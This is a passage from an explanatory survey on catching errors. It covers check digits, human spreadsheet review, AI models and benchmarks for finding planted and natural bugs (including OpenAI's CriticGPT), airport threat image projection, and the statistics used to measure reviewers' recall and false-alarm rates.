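| Row 44 instead of row 49 | Recomputation, control total, full rerun | Unit check, rough estimate |
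| Flipped sign | Recomputation or a full rerun with a different program | Control total, unit check, rough estimate |

Outsiders could not have recalculated Lyft's forecast, because the release did not include the company's internal projections. Similarly, Herndon and colleagues needed the original spreadsheet to find out why their results differed from the published ones.

### Numbers that check themselves

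Some numbers include an extra digit that depends on all the others, so that a copying error becomes visible. The ten-digit ISBN, which identified books until 2007, is a good example. To check one, multiply the first digit by 10, the second by 9 and so on down to 1, then add the products. The sum must be a multiple of 11. Here is the check for 0-306-40615-2:

| Digit | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
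|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 27 | 0 | 42 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The products add up to 132, which is 12 times 11. If someone copies the first 6 as an 8, the sum rises by 7 × 2 = 14, to 146. Dividing 146 by 11 leaves a remainder of 3, so the number is invalid.

Changing any single digit produces a sum that isn't a multiple of 11. If the digit has weight $w$ and changes by $e$, the sum changes by $we$. The weight is between 1 and 10, and the change is between 1 and 10 in either direction, so neither is a multiple of 11. Because 11 is prime, $we$ isn't a multiple of 11 either. The original sum is a multiple of 11, so the new sum can't be.

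Swapping two different digits also invalidates the sum. If $a$ has weight $w$ and $b$ has weight $v$, the swap changes the sum by $(w-v)(b-a)$, and again neither factor is a multiple of 11.

The method would miss some single-digit errors if it used 10 instead of 11. For example, changing a digit with weight 5 by 2 would change the sum by exactly 10. The drawback of using 11 is that the last digit sometimes has to be 10, which publishers write as X.

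Two wrong digits in an ISBN-10 can cancel each other out. In 0-306-40615-2, changing the 3 to a 4 adds 9 to the weighted sum and changing the 5 to a 6 adds 2, so 0-406-40616-2 also passes because its sum, 143, is a multiple of 11. If several digits are wrong at random, the number passes about one time in 11. A hash makes such coincidences negligibly rare, but it is impractical to calculate by hand.

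A check digit protects only against copying errors. If a publisher prints another book's ISBN on a cover, the check digit will still be valid. In Lyft's case, a check digit calculated from the 50 in an internal forecast would not have matched the 500 in the press release. But if someone had typed 500 into the forecast, the software would have calculated a valid check digit for the wrong number.

### People inspecting spreadsheets

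People miss many errors in spreadsheets even when they are looking for them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors on average. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

If all the errors had been equally hard and the students had missed them independently, three students together would have found $1-0.37^3$, or 95%, of them. The shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone, though a group can also fail to report an error that one member noticed.

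For *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1997), Dennis Galletta and colleagues had 113 business students look for errors planted in spreadsheets. The students found only about half of the errors, and those who worked on paper did better than those who worked on a screen.

In the discount experiment, 49% of the code reviewers noticed the wrong operator. Galletta's students did about as well and Panko's students did better, but nobody had told the code reviewers to expect an error. Errors in spreadsheets are also harder to spot because a cell normally displays its result and hides its formula. A reader of Reinhart and Rogoff's summary would have seen a plausible average but not the range of cells used to calculate it.

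### AI models checking calculations

Inspired by the black-plastic case, volunteers started The Black Spatula Project to investigate how well language models find errors in scientific papers. Heise's *No more calculation errors?* describes tests with two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Checking a paper cost between 15 cents and several dollars. Heise also cites *Nature* for the project's false-alarm rate of about 10%, without explaining whether this is a share of the error reports or of the papers.

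Newer models make very few mistakes on short calculations. *MedPhysBench* (2026) gave models worksheets from medical physics, half of them with a planted error. These are the results for four models from 2026:

| Model | Planted errors reported | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 of 75 | 1 of 75 | 100% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 148 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 98.7% | 100% |
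| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 148 of 150 | 2 of 150 | 98.7% | 98.7% |

Each model also located every error it reported. In a second format, where the models checked a result instead of a worksheet, GPT-6.1 Sol reported 145 of the 150 errors. Gemini reported all 150 but gave the right correction for only 142, so a model can correctly flag a number as wrong and still suggest another wrong number.

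These models would probably have had no trouble multiplying 7,000 by 60. A model can check the answer to such an exercise by working it out itself and comparing.

The precision figures depend on the share of calculations that were wrong, which was half. If only one calculation in 1,000 were wrong, a model with Claude's false-alarm rate of 2 in 150 would raise about 13 false alarms for each real error. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate well, but even a very accurate model could produce mostly false alarms when errors are this rare.

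### AI models checking papers and accounts

Whole papers are harder to check and score. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models searched 200 mathematical preprints for 717 known defects, most identified from corrections in later versions. The defects are false or unsupported steps, and the test excludes typos. It measures how many known defects a model finds but doesn't penalize extra reports.

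GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, and the other models reported 2 to 7. The papers had fewer than four known defects each on average, so if each report described a different problem, at most about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's reports could match a known defect. The rest might be false alarms or real defects that nobody had listed.

Planting errors makes it clearer what a checker should find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) used language models to insert errors that invalidate key claims in published papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Any error that a checker misses in this test is therefore serious.

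In company accounts, many numbers have to agree with one another. For example, year-end cash appears on both the balance sheet and the cash-flow statement. *FinVerBench* (2026) uses this to test models. It changes numbers in real company filings by known amounts and includes unaltered filings to measure false alarms. Varying the amounts shows how large an error must be before a model detects it. The paper also cites FinAuditing, a 2025 benchmark on which models' accuracy fell by 60% to 90% on tasks involving several documents with a hierarchical structure.

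An ordinary program can compare two cash figures without error once someone tells it where they are. A language model is more useful for finding figures that should match but have different names. After noticing a mismatch, a checker must also work out what kind of error caused it. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 were good at noticing that statements did not match the underlying transactions, but much worse at identifying the type of error. Their results fell further when a statement contained several errors. Both models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

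Models still have trouble when there are several errors. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) asked models to find a broken rule in records of trades. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found it 93% of the time when it was the only defect but 30% of the time when the records contained a second one. GLM-5's rate fell from 78% to 32%. The prompts wrongly told the models that someone had tampered with exactly one record, so a model that found the other defect had reason to stop there.

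The researchers made a similar mistake in their first answer key. It listed only one defect in the records that contained two, so correct reports of the other defect were counted as false alarms.

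## Training people and models to find planted errors

People who plant an error know where it is, so they can tell at once whether a reviewer has found it, which is rarely possible with real errors. OpenAI used planted errors to train an AI reviewer in 2024, and many airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to keep security officers alert. Both hope that practice on planted errors also helps with real ones, but for models this is only partly true.

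### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training favors answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook a bug, the training can reward it. To help raters find bugs, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It reads a question and an answer, usually a short Python program, then quotes the passages that look wrong and explains the problems.

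Most of its training examples began with a contractor breaking a program:

1. The contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserting subtle bugs, and describes each one as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing AI critic on the program three times and checks that it misses each bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
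3. The contractor compares four critiques of the broken program. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own descriptions. The ratings cover whether a critique mentions the planted bug, whether it misses other serious problems, whether it contains trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that it writes critiques the reward model scores highly.

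Planting a bug makes critiques easier to judge. Suppose a contractor changes `>=` to `>`. One critique points out the boundary error, and another is a well-written complaint about variable names. A rater who hadn't noticed the error might prefer the second critique, but the contractor who planted it will not. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a planted bug to refer to.

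Most versions of CriticGPT also search for a good critique at the time of use. The critic writes four openings, each quoting and discussing one passage, and keeps the best two. It then continues each of those in four ways, again keeps the best two, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The program picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

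where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ sets how much extra length is worth. A larger $\lambda$ gives a longer list that catches more real bugs and contains more false alarms.

### What CriticGPT caught

For comparison, OpenAI had contractors write their own critiques. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews with few comments, and also to unfamiliar software libraries and very hard bugs. They expect that some people could beat the models.

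Another test used errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and a human rater had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of comparisons. The paper's margin of error implies a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 67%, so the preference is real but modest. The test did not measure how many errors each critique found. The lead may have shrunk because CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs, or because people could find every error in this test.

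Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of error. This result is less certain than the others because GPT-4, rather than people, graded the critiques. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors, with no known bug to refer to, ranked critiques too inconsistently to train a good reward model.

CriticGPT also invented bugs. When it reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only from one folder, it correctly reported that the check on the file's location was too weak, but it also complained that the program opened files only for reading. Models invented problems or raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT.

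In the experiments with human-machine teams, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The teams' critiques were more complete than those of people working alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but had fewer invented or trivial problems, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of people working alone in 60% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone.

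OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers they checked. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged, and a persuasive critique can also lead a rater to give a lower score.

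Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference on a harder task, in which contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem without running the code. This task is closer to judging a minimal pair than the others are, although the two solutions could differ in many places. McAleese and colleagues think the critic had too little computation, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution and the critic had only one at each critique.

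They did not measure whether better critiques lead to better chatbots. They assume that raters who catch more bugs will produce better training data, but note that a critic with consistent biases could make the data worse.

Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped the methods behind OpenAI's later reviewer in Codex, but they do not say whether OpenAI still plants bugs to train the reviewer.

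### How planted errors differ from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors". The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely planted. Without the search, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural errors, though ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT had better precision and recall on natural errors than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so at least part of what it learned carried over to them.

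One reason for the difference is that a planted error is added to a correct program, so it conflicts with the rest of the code. A model that misunderstands a task may instead write a whole program that fits its misunderstanding.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared planted errors with language models' own errors on the same programming tasks. Annotators planted errors by making one to four small edits to correct programs, and the models' errors came from failed attempts by two language models. GPT-5.2 repaired 68% of the programs that annotators had broken but only 17% to 20% of the models' failed attempts. When it saw the output of failed tests, it repaired 45% to 50% of the models' attempts, but its repair rate for the annotators' programs did not change.

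One of these tasks required the sum of each row in a table. Both models wrote `axis=0`, which adds up the columns, instead of `axis=1`. In one of the programs, as with the Firefox typo, the comment above the incorrect line described the right operation, "Sum the rows of the array".

In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 AI reviewers checked code for 42 chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had made by accident (5.6%) and 9 of 504 that a mutation tool had planted in the same designs (1.8%). Planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones in this test, but harder in OpenAI's. The results can differ because OpenAI's contractors were trying to fool a critic, while a mutation tool changes an operator without regard to how visible the change is. OpenAI's natural errors were also ones that somebody had already noticed.

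*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a far larger gap, with the F1 score of AI reviewers falling from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test contained only real code changes. The planted bugs were small, familiar and unambiguous, with exactly one in each sample. Scoring may explain part of the drop, since a correct report of an unlisted error can be counted as a false alarm.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separates two causes of the gap between a model's performance on planted errors and its performance in practice. The researchers trained a small model to detect where a programmer had used the wrong variable, with a planted error in half of the training programs. The model was nearly perfect on a test of the same kind. When they replaced the planted errors in the test with real ones, recall fell by 56% and precision by only 7%. They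 then added enough correct code to make errors as rare as they are in practice, and precision dropped to 3%. The model missed real errors mostly because the planted ones were unrealistic, and it raised false alarms because errors were far more common in its training data than in practice.

### Planted contract problems

*XLaw-JP-27B*, a Japanese legal model released in 2026, gives a discouraging result for contracts. To train it, Andrew Shin had a model insert one-sided terms of 26 types, including unlimited liability for one side and a right to cut prices unilaterally, into 322 sound clauses from government model contracts. That model then reviewed the altered clauses, and Shin trained *XLaw-JP-27B* on 373 reviews that covered every required point, along with other legal material.

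The test used clauses from the Japan Patent Office's model contracts. Each clause had a checklist of three to six points taken from the official expert commentary, and the score was the share of those points that a review mentioned. The untrained model scored 0.240, and the one trained on planted problems scored 0.242. After a second round with 34 types of problem and 557 reviews, the score was 0.240. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.475, though it had also prepared the checklists and graded the answers.

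Shin concludes that skill at spotting planted problems does not transfer to the checklists, which emphasize a startup's particular concerns, such as a later sale of the company. For example, one trademark clause guarded against a rule that lets anyone seek to cancel a registration if the licensee misuses the trademark. The trained model wrote a fluent general review but missed this risk. However, Shin gives no score for spotting the planted problems, so the model may never have learned that skill. The planted problems were also whole terms, not single words, so the result is weak evidence about whether a trained model would catch a missing "not".

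### Training on both kinds

In the 2022 experiment, He and colleagues also tested a remedy. They first trained their model on about 150,000 planted errors per type, then on a few hundred real errors among tens of thousands of correct functions. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report on real code. The tests had 336 wrong variables among 61,539 correct functions and 491 wrong operators among 41,303.

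| Training | Wrong variables found | False alarms | Wrong operators found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real errors only | 0 | 0 | 127 | about 140 |
| Both, mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Planted errors, then planted errors among mostly correct code | 21 | about 40 | 29 | about 80 |
| Planted errors, then real errors among mostly correct code | 46 | about 25 | 216 | about 200 |

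After training on planted errors and then on real ones, the model found nearly as many wrong operators as it did after training on planted errors alone, and it raised less than a tenth as many false alarms. For wrong variables, the false alarms almost disappeared, but the model still missed 290 of the 336 errors.

The order of training matters because planted errors outnumbered real wrong variables by about 235 to 1 in the mixed set, so the real ones had little influence. A realistic base rate is not enough by itself, since the model found far fewer errors when the second stage also used planted errors (fourth row).

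Real examples are also flawed as training data. In 100 of the model's wrong-operator reports on current projects, He and colleagues found 6 bugs, 80 matters of style and 14 false alarms. The model had learned to report style because programmers' real fixes include many style corrections. After filtering these out, they found 37 bugs in another 100 reports.

Choi and colleagues used both planted and reference errors to train a larger language model to repair programs. The model alternates between breaking a program and fixing it. It earns a reward for planting a bug that it can repair in some attempts but not in others, so the bugs get harder as it improves. The planted bugs also became less realistic, and the model got worse at repairing bugs made by people.

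The researchers then added 900 reference bugs from the same four sources as the test. They rewarded the model for planting similar bugs and also gave it some of the reference bugs to repair. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% with the planted bugs alone and 36.1% with the reference bugs added. The largest gains were on errors that language models had made naturally, where one repair rate rose from 8.7% to 21.3%. On bugs that annotators had planted, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%. Even 50 reference bugs helped, but a trainer needs examples of the kind of error that the model will meet.

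Other researchers try to make the planted errors more natural. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learned to plant bugs by training on real repairs in reverse, with the repaired file as input and the original mistake as the target output. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to add features to existing projects and collected the cases where an agent accidentally broke something. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other collections, and a conference version of *BugPilot* reports an advantage of over 4%. Microsoft (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did 25% worse on the accidental bugs than on an existing set of planted ones. A model trained on both accidental and deliberate bugs solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which come from real software projects.

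In *SWE-Synth* (2025), people who tried to tell planted bugs from real ones were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. This shows that the planted bugs looked real, but not that training on them would teach a model where to look for bugs.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that a model told only to plant bugs tends to make superficial one-line changes, which teach it little about repair. Removing large amounts of code and drawing on a project's past changes both worked better. These methods may not suit reviewers of single-token errors, because a failing test can make a one-line bug easy to repair, but a reviewer without that test still has to notice the bug.

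All the gains in these recent experiments are in repair, where the model is told that something is wrong, so they are only indirect evidence that training on planted errors would improve a reviewer.

*CIVER* (2026), which is closer to review, trains a checker to score an AI reviewer's findings. Repairing the reported defect should change the score a lot, while editing an unrelated part of the code should barely change it. This penalizes a checker that responds to any edit, as GPT-4 did with equivalent mutants. The trained checker told defective code from repaired code with 77% accuracy on matched pairs.

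### A reviewer trained on past bugs

Some developers now train models on real bugs instead of planted ones. SWE-check, a reviewer in the Windsurf code editor, learned from bugs that programmers introduced into public projects. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) explains that the company matched old changes with the bugs they caused. In training, the model receives the project as it was just after such a change and has to report the bugs.

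*Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares SWE-check with Claude Opus 4.6. On bugs from the same collection as the training data, SWE-check's F1 score was 0.09 lower before training, and training closed the gap. On bugs from the code of Cognition, the company behind Windsurf, training only narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29. The benefit of training on real errors from one set of projects therefore carried over only partly to another, so planted errors are not the only training material with this weakness.

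The reward for each review was half its precision plus its recall:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P + R$$

A review that finds one of two bugs and raises no false alarms gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. One that finds both bugs but adds two false alarms gets 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. If the change has no bugs, an empty review gets the full 1.5 and one that reports any bug gets 0. This scoring strongly rewards the model for staying silent about correct code, a behavior it could not learn from a training set where every program is broken.

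It may seem odd that recall has twice the weight of precision, because early versions had raised too many false alarms and the team had decided to emphasize precision. They measured overall performance with

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

and chose the reward to approximate small improvements in this score. A small gain in precision raises the score $4R^2/P^2$ times as much as an equal gain in recall. That ratio is one half when recall is about 35% of precision, so the weights suit a model that starts out missing many bugs.

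### Imaginary weapons in luggage scans

People tend to miss rare targets, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts recorded X-ray images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags and tells security officers whether they caught them. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), the system is also meant to motivate officers and measure their performance. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many projected weapons must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

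At the European airport in the study, officers caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 officers rated how realistic 600 of the threat images were, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon was in an odd position, such as passing through another object, or because no attacker would have put it there. They judged 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a suitcase or other bag.

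Unrealistic images could teach officers to look for signs of projection instead of weapons. They also make the 88% hit rate hard to interpret, because threats in unrealistic images are probably easier to find than real ones. The hit rate is more useful for comparing officers, since those who catch more projected threats also do better on a certification test.

Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that projection still serves its purpose because most of the images look realistic. But the study measured realism and did not compare officers who worked with and without projection. The researchers assume that projection helps officers catch real weapons and that the feedback motivates them. The laboratory experiment with short bursts of common targets gives some support to the first assumption, although false alarms also rose.

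Officers also train on computers away from the checkpoint. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies which found that officers need this training when they start and regularly afterward to detect threats well. Many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality, so officers first have to learn to recognize them. Projection can keep officers looking for threats, but it is a slow way to teach them what an unfamiliar weapon looks like.

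### Teaching developers

Code reviewers also need both attention and knowledge. The one-sentence instruction to look for security problems directed reviewers' attention, but the experiment measured only one review, immediately afterward. Security training could supply the missing knowledge, but the experiment did not include any, so it cannot show whether training works or how long the benefit lasts.

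Records from the Chromium browser are weak evidence that experience with security fixes helps, but the reviewers weren't randomly assigned, and people who choose security work may already be more careful. A proper test would train a random half of a group of developers, wait a few months and have everyone review new code. That code should include some kinds of errors that the training didn't cover, because a developer who has practiced on wrong operators might still overlook a wrong variable.

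## Measuring how many decisive errors are caught

To measure how well a reviewer works, a team needs to know the reviewer's recall and false-alarm rate (the share of correct items that the reviewer flags). Both are easy to calculate if somebody already knows which items are wrong.

### Choosing the errors

Testers can plant errors, take historical ones from a project's past repairs, or look for natural ones in current work.

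A planted error is easy to make and comes with a correct version of the same text. The tester can also choose the kind of error, such as wrong comparison operators. But planted errors can be easier or harder to find than real ones, as with the bugs that contractors inserted to train CriticGPT.

Historical errors are real, but a test can include only those that somebody found, so it will lack any kind of error that everyone overlooks. The repair also doesn't always show where the error was. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) identified the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions. In 113 of the functions, the repair left all of these statements unchanged, often because it only added a check before them. A test that rewarded reviewers for pointing to the repaired lines could count a correct report as a miss.

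Natural errors are realistic in kind and frequency, but measuring recall requires finding all of them. If one change in 1,000 is wrong, collecting 100 errors means thoroughly checking about 100,000 changes. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected errors with less effort by taking a model's solutions to programming exercises and keeping the 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones.

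Failed tests can also mislabel correct work. *RTLReviewBench* reports that 6 of its 120 supposedly faulty chip designs had no logic error and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Reviewers were right to pass these six designs, which accounted for half of the apparent misses.

### Adding correct items and counting hits

A test needs correct items to measure false alarms. It needs many of them because the low-prevalence effect suggests that people will catch more errors in a test where half the items are wrong than in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

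The items used to measure false alarms must actually be free of errors. When Dong read every flag that an AI reviewer had raised on supposedly clean reports and data, some of the flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore partly reflect the test builder's mistakes.

The measured catch rate also depends on which reports count as hits. In the chip test, Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Counting every correct label as a hit would credit the model with catching many errors it had not found.

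A tester who uses a language model to match reports to errors can check that model too. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), the judging models compared reviewers' findings with a list of real defects and six sham ones per document. Any match to a sham defect was a mistake by the judge.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 changes are decisively wrong. A reviewer has 80% recall and wrongly flags 2% of the correct changes.

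| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct changes | about 200 | about 9,790 | 9,990 |

Of the reviewer's 208 flags, 8 are real errors. That is a precision of about 4%, so someone has to check 26 flags for every real error. In a test where half the changes were wrong, the same reviewer would have a precision of 98%.

Even if the reviewer caught all 10 errors, precision would rise only to 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 29%. When errors are rare, a team that wants usable reports has to measure the false-alarm rate very precisely, and 100 correct items are too few. If the reviewer flags 2 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. At this base rate, precision could then be anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

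Pinzger and colleagues' system, which used Claude Opus 5.5, flagged 94% of vulnerable functions but also 54% of the repaired ones. Its precision was 63% on a test with equal numbers of each. They calculate that precision would be about 5% in a project where 3% of functions were vulnerable.

### Scoring by minimal pairs

In pair scoring, the reviewer sees the wrong and right versions separately and gets credit only if it flags the wrong one and passes the right one, so a reviewer that flags everything scores zero.

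Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The table shows results for four of these models on the same 1,000 pairs, along with the expected results for two reviewers that ignore the code. F1, which combines precision and recall and was used in the contract tests, treats every function as a separate item.

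| Reviewer | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Flips a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

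Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.2 had the same F1 score as a reviewer that flags everything, but Grok judged more than twice as many pairs correctly as GPT-5.2. Across models and benchmarks, F1 mostly reflected how often a model flagged both versions in a pair and had almost no relation to the share of pairs it judged correctly.

The coin beats 65 of the 68 models on correct pairs, but it also reverses 25% of all pairs, flagging the right version and passing the wrong one. A reviewer that flags any item with probability $p$, regardless of content, gets a pair correct with probability $p(1-p)$ and reverses it with the same probability. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. The coin then scores 0, Qwen3-8B 9.5 percentage points and Opus 4.8 15.8, so Opus moves ahead of the much smaller Qwen model. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was statistically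 indistinguishable from zero.

Almost all the models gave both versions the same verdict more often than if they had judged each independently. Their verdicts depended mostly on the code the versions shared, not on the edit.

Newer models with better tools are more accurate. In the test by Pinzger and colleagues, Opus 5.5 could search the whole project and judged 42% of 200 pairs correctly. It reversed only 2.5%, but it flagged both versions in more than half the pairs. Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. In *RTLReviewBench*, where the reviewer gets a specification for each short chip design, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 94.7% of pairs correctly.

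Showing both versions together makes the task easier but introduces order bias. When asked which of two chip designs was correct, Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of 114 pairs after the order was swapped.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a reviewer catches all 300 planted errors in a test. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the errors are independent, the chance of this result is

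$$(1-m)^{300}$$

A reviewer that misses 1% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 errors in a test. A perfect score on that test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. If a reviewer catches all $n$ errors in a test, the rule of three gives this upper limit as $3/n$, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is close to $e^{-3}$, or 5%. To show that a reviewer misses fewer than one error in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 planted errors and no misses.

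The rule also applies to false alarms. In the medical physics test, GPT-6.1 Sol raised none on 150 correct worksheets, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, the reviewer in the example above had a precision of 4%.

The usual formula for a margin of error, which relies on a normal approximation, is misleading here because it gives a margin of zero for 300 hits out of 300. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for tests of language models, found that intervals based on this approximation are unreliable for small tests and that better methods exist. For 8 hits out of 10, an exact method gives a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. For 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

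All these calculations assume that the items are independent. If a tester runs a reviewer three times on each of eight programs, the 24 results contain much less information than results on 24 different programs. Kwon (2026) compared versions of an AI reviewer this way in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Kwon treated the runs as independent and calculated a 1.7% chance that equally good reviewers would differ this much, which most journals would accept as significant.

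But the versions differed on only five of the eight programs. The first did better on all five, but if the two were equally good, one or the other would do so 6.25% of the time by chance. Kwon concluded that the test could not show a difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives examples in which accounting for related questions more than tripled the standard error, and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every published score.

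Even a precise result applies only to the exact instructions the reviewer was given. When Dong added one sentence telling an AI reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, recall rose by 31 percentage points and the false-alarm rate rose by 21.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors a text contains. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

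Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the 15 must be half the total, so there are about 30:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers the two reviewers found, and $m$ is the number they both found. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, which leaves about 5 unfound. Chapman's version of the formula, which works better with small counts, gives

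$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1 \approx 29.5$$

The standard error is about 3.4, so the true number of unfound errors could easily be 0 or 10.

*“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions. They didn't know the true number of defects in any session, so they could not check the estimates directly.

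The formula assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one did. Suppose the text contains another 20 errors that depend on distant code neither reviewer reads. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate is still 30, which implies 5 unfound errors. The true total is 50, with 25 unfound. The formula also underestimates the total, though less severely, when some errors are easier to find than others, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones.

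False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two AI reviews of the same 600 lines of code reported 15 and 6 issues, with 4 in common. The simple formula gives a total of 22.5 issues, 5.5 of which neither review reported. But if 5 of the issues that only the first review reported were false alarms, the estimate would fall to 15 issues, with 3 unreported. The researchers caution that a low overlap does not show that the extra findings are correct.

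### Why two 80% reviewers rarely make 96%

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%, so together they catch 96%. *Context Engineering* (2026) uses this formula to argue that two tools that each catch 55% of errors would catch 79.8% together. Reviewers with the same blind spots do worse. If each misses a share $q$ of errors and the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$, the share they both miss is

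$$q^2 + \varphi\, q(1-q)$$

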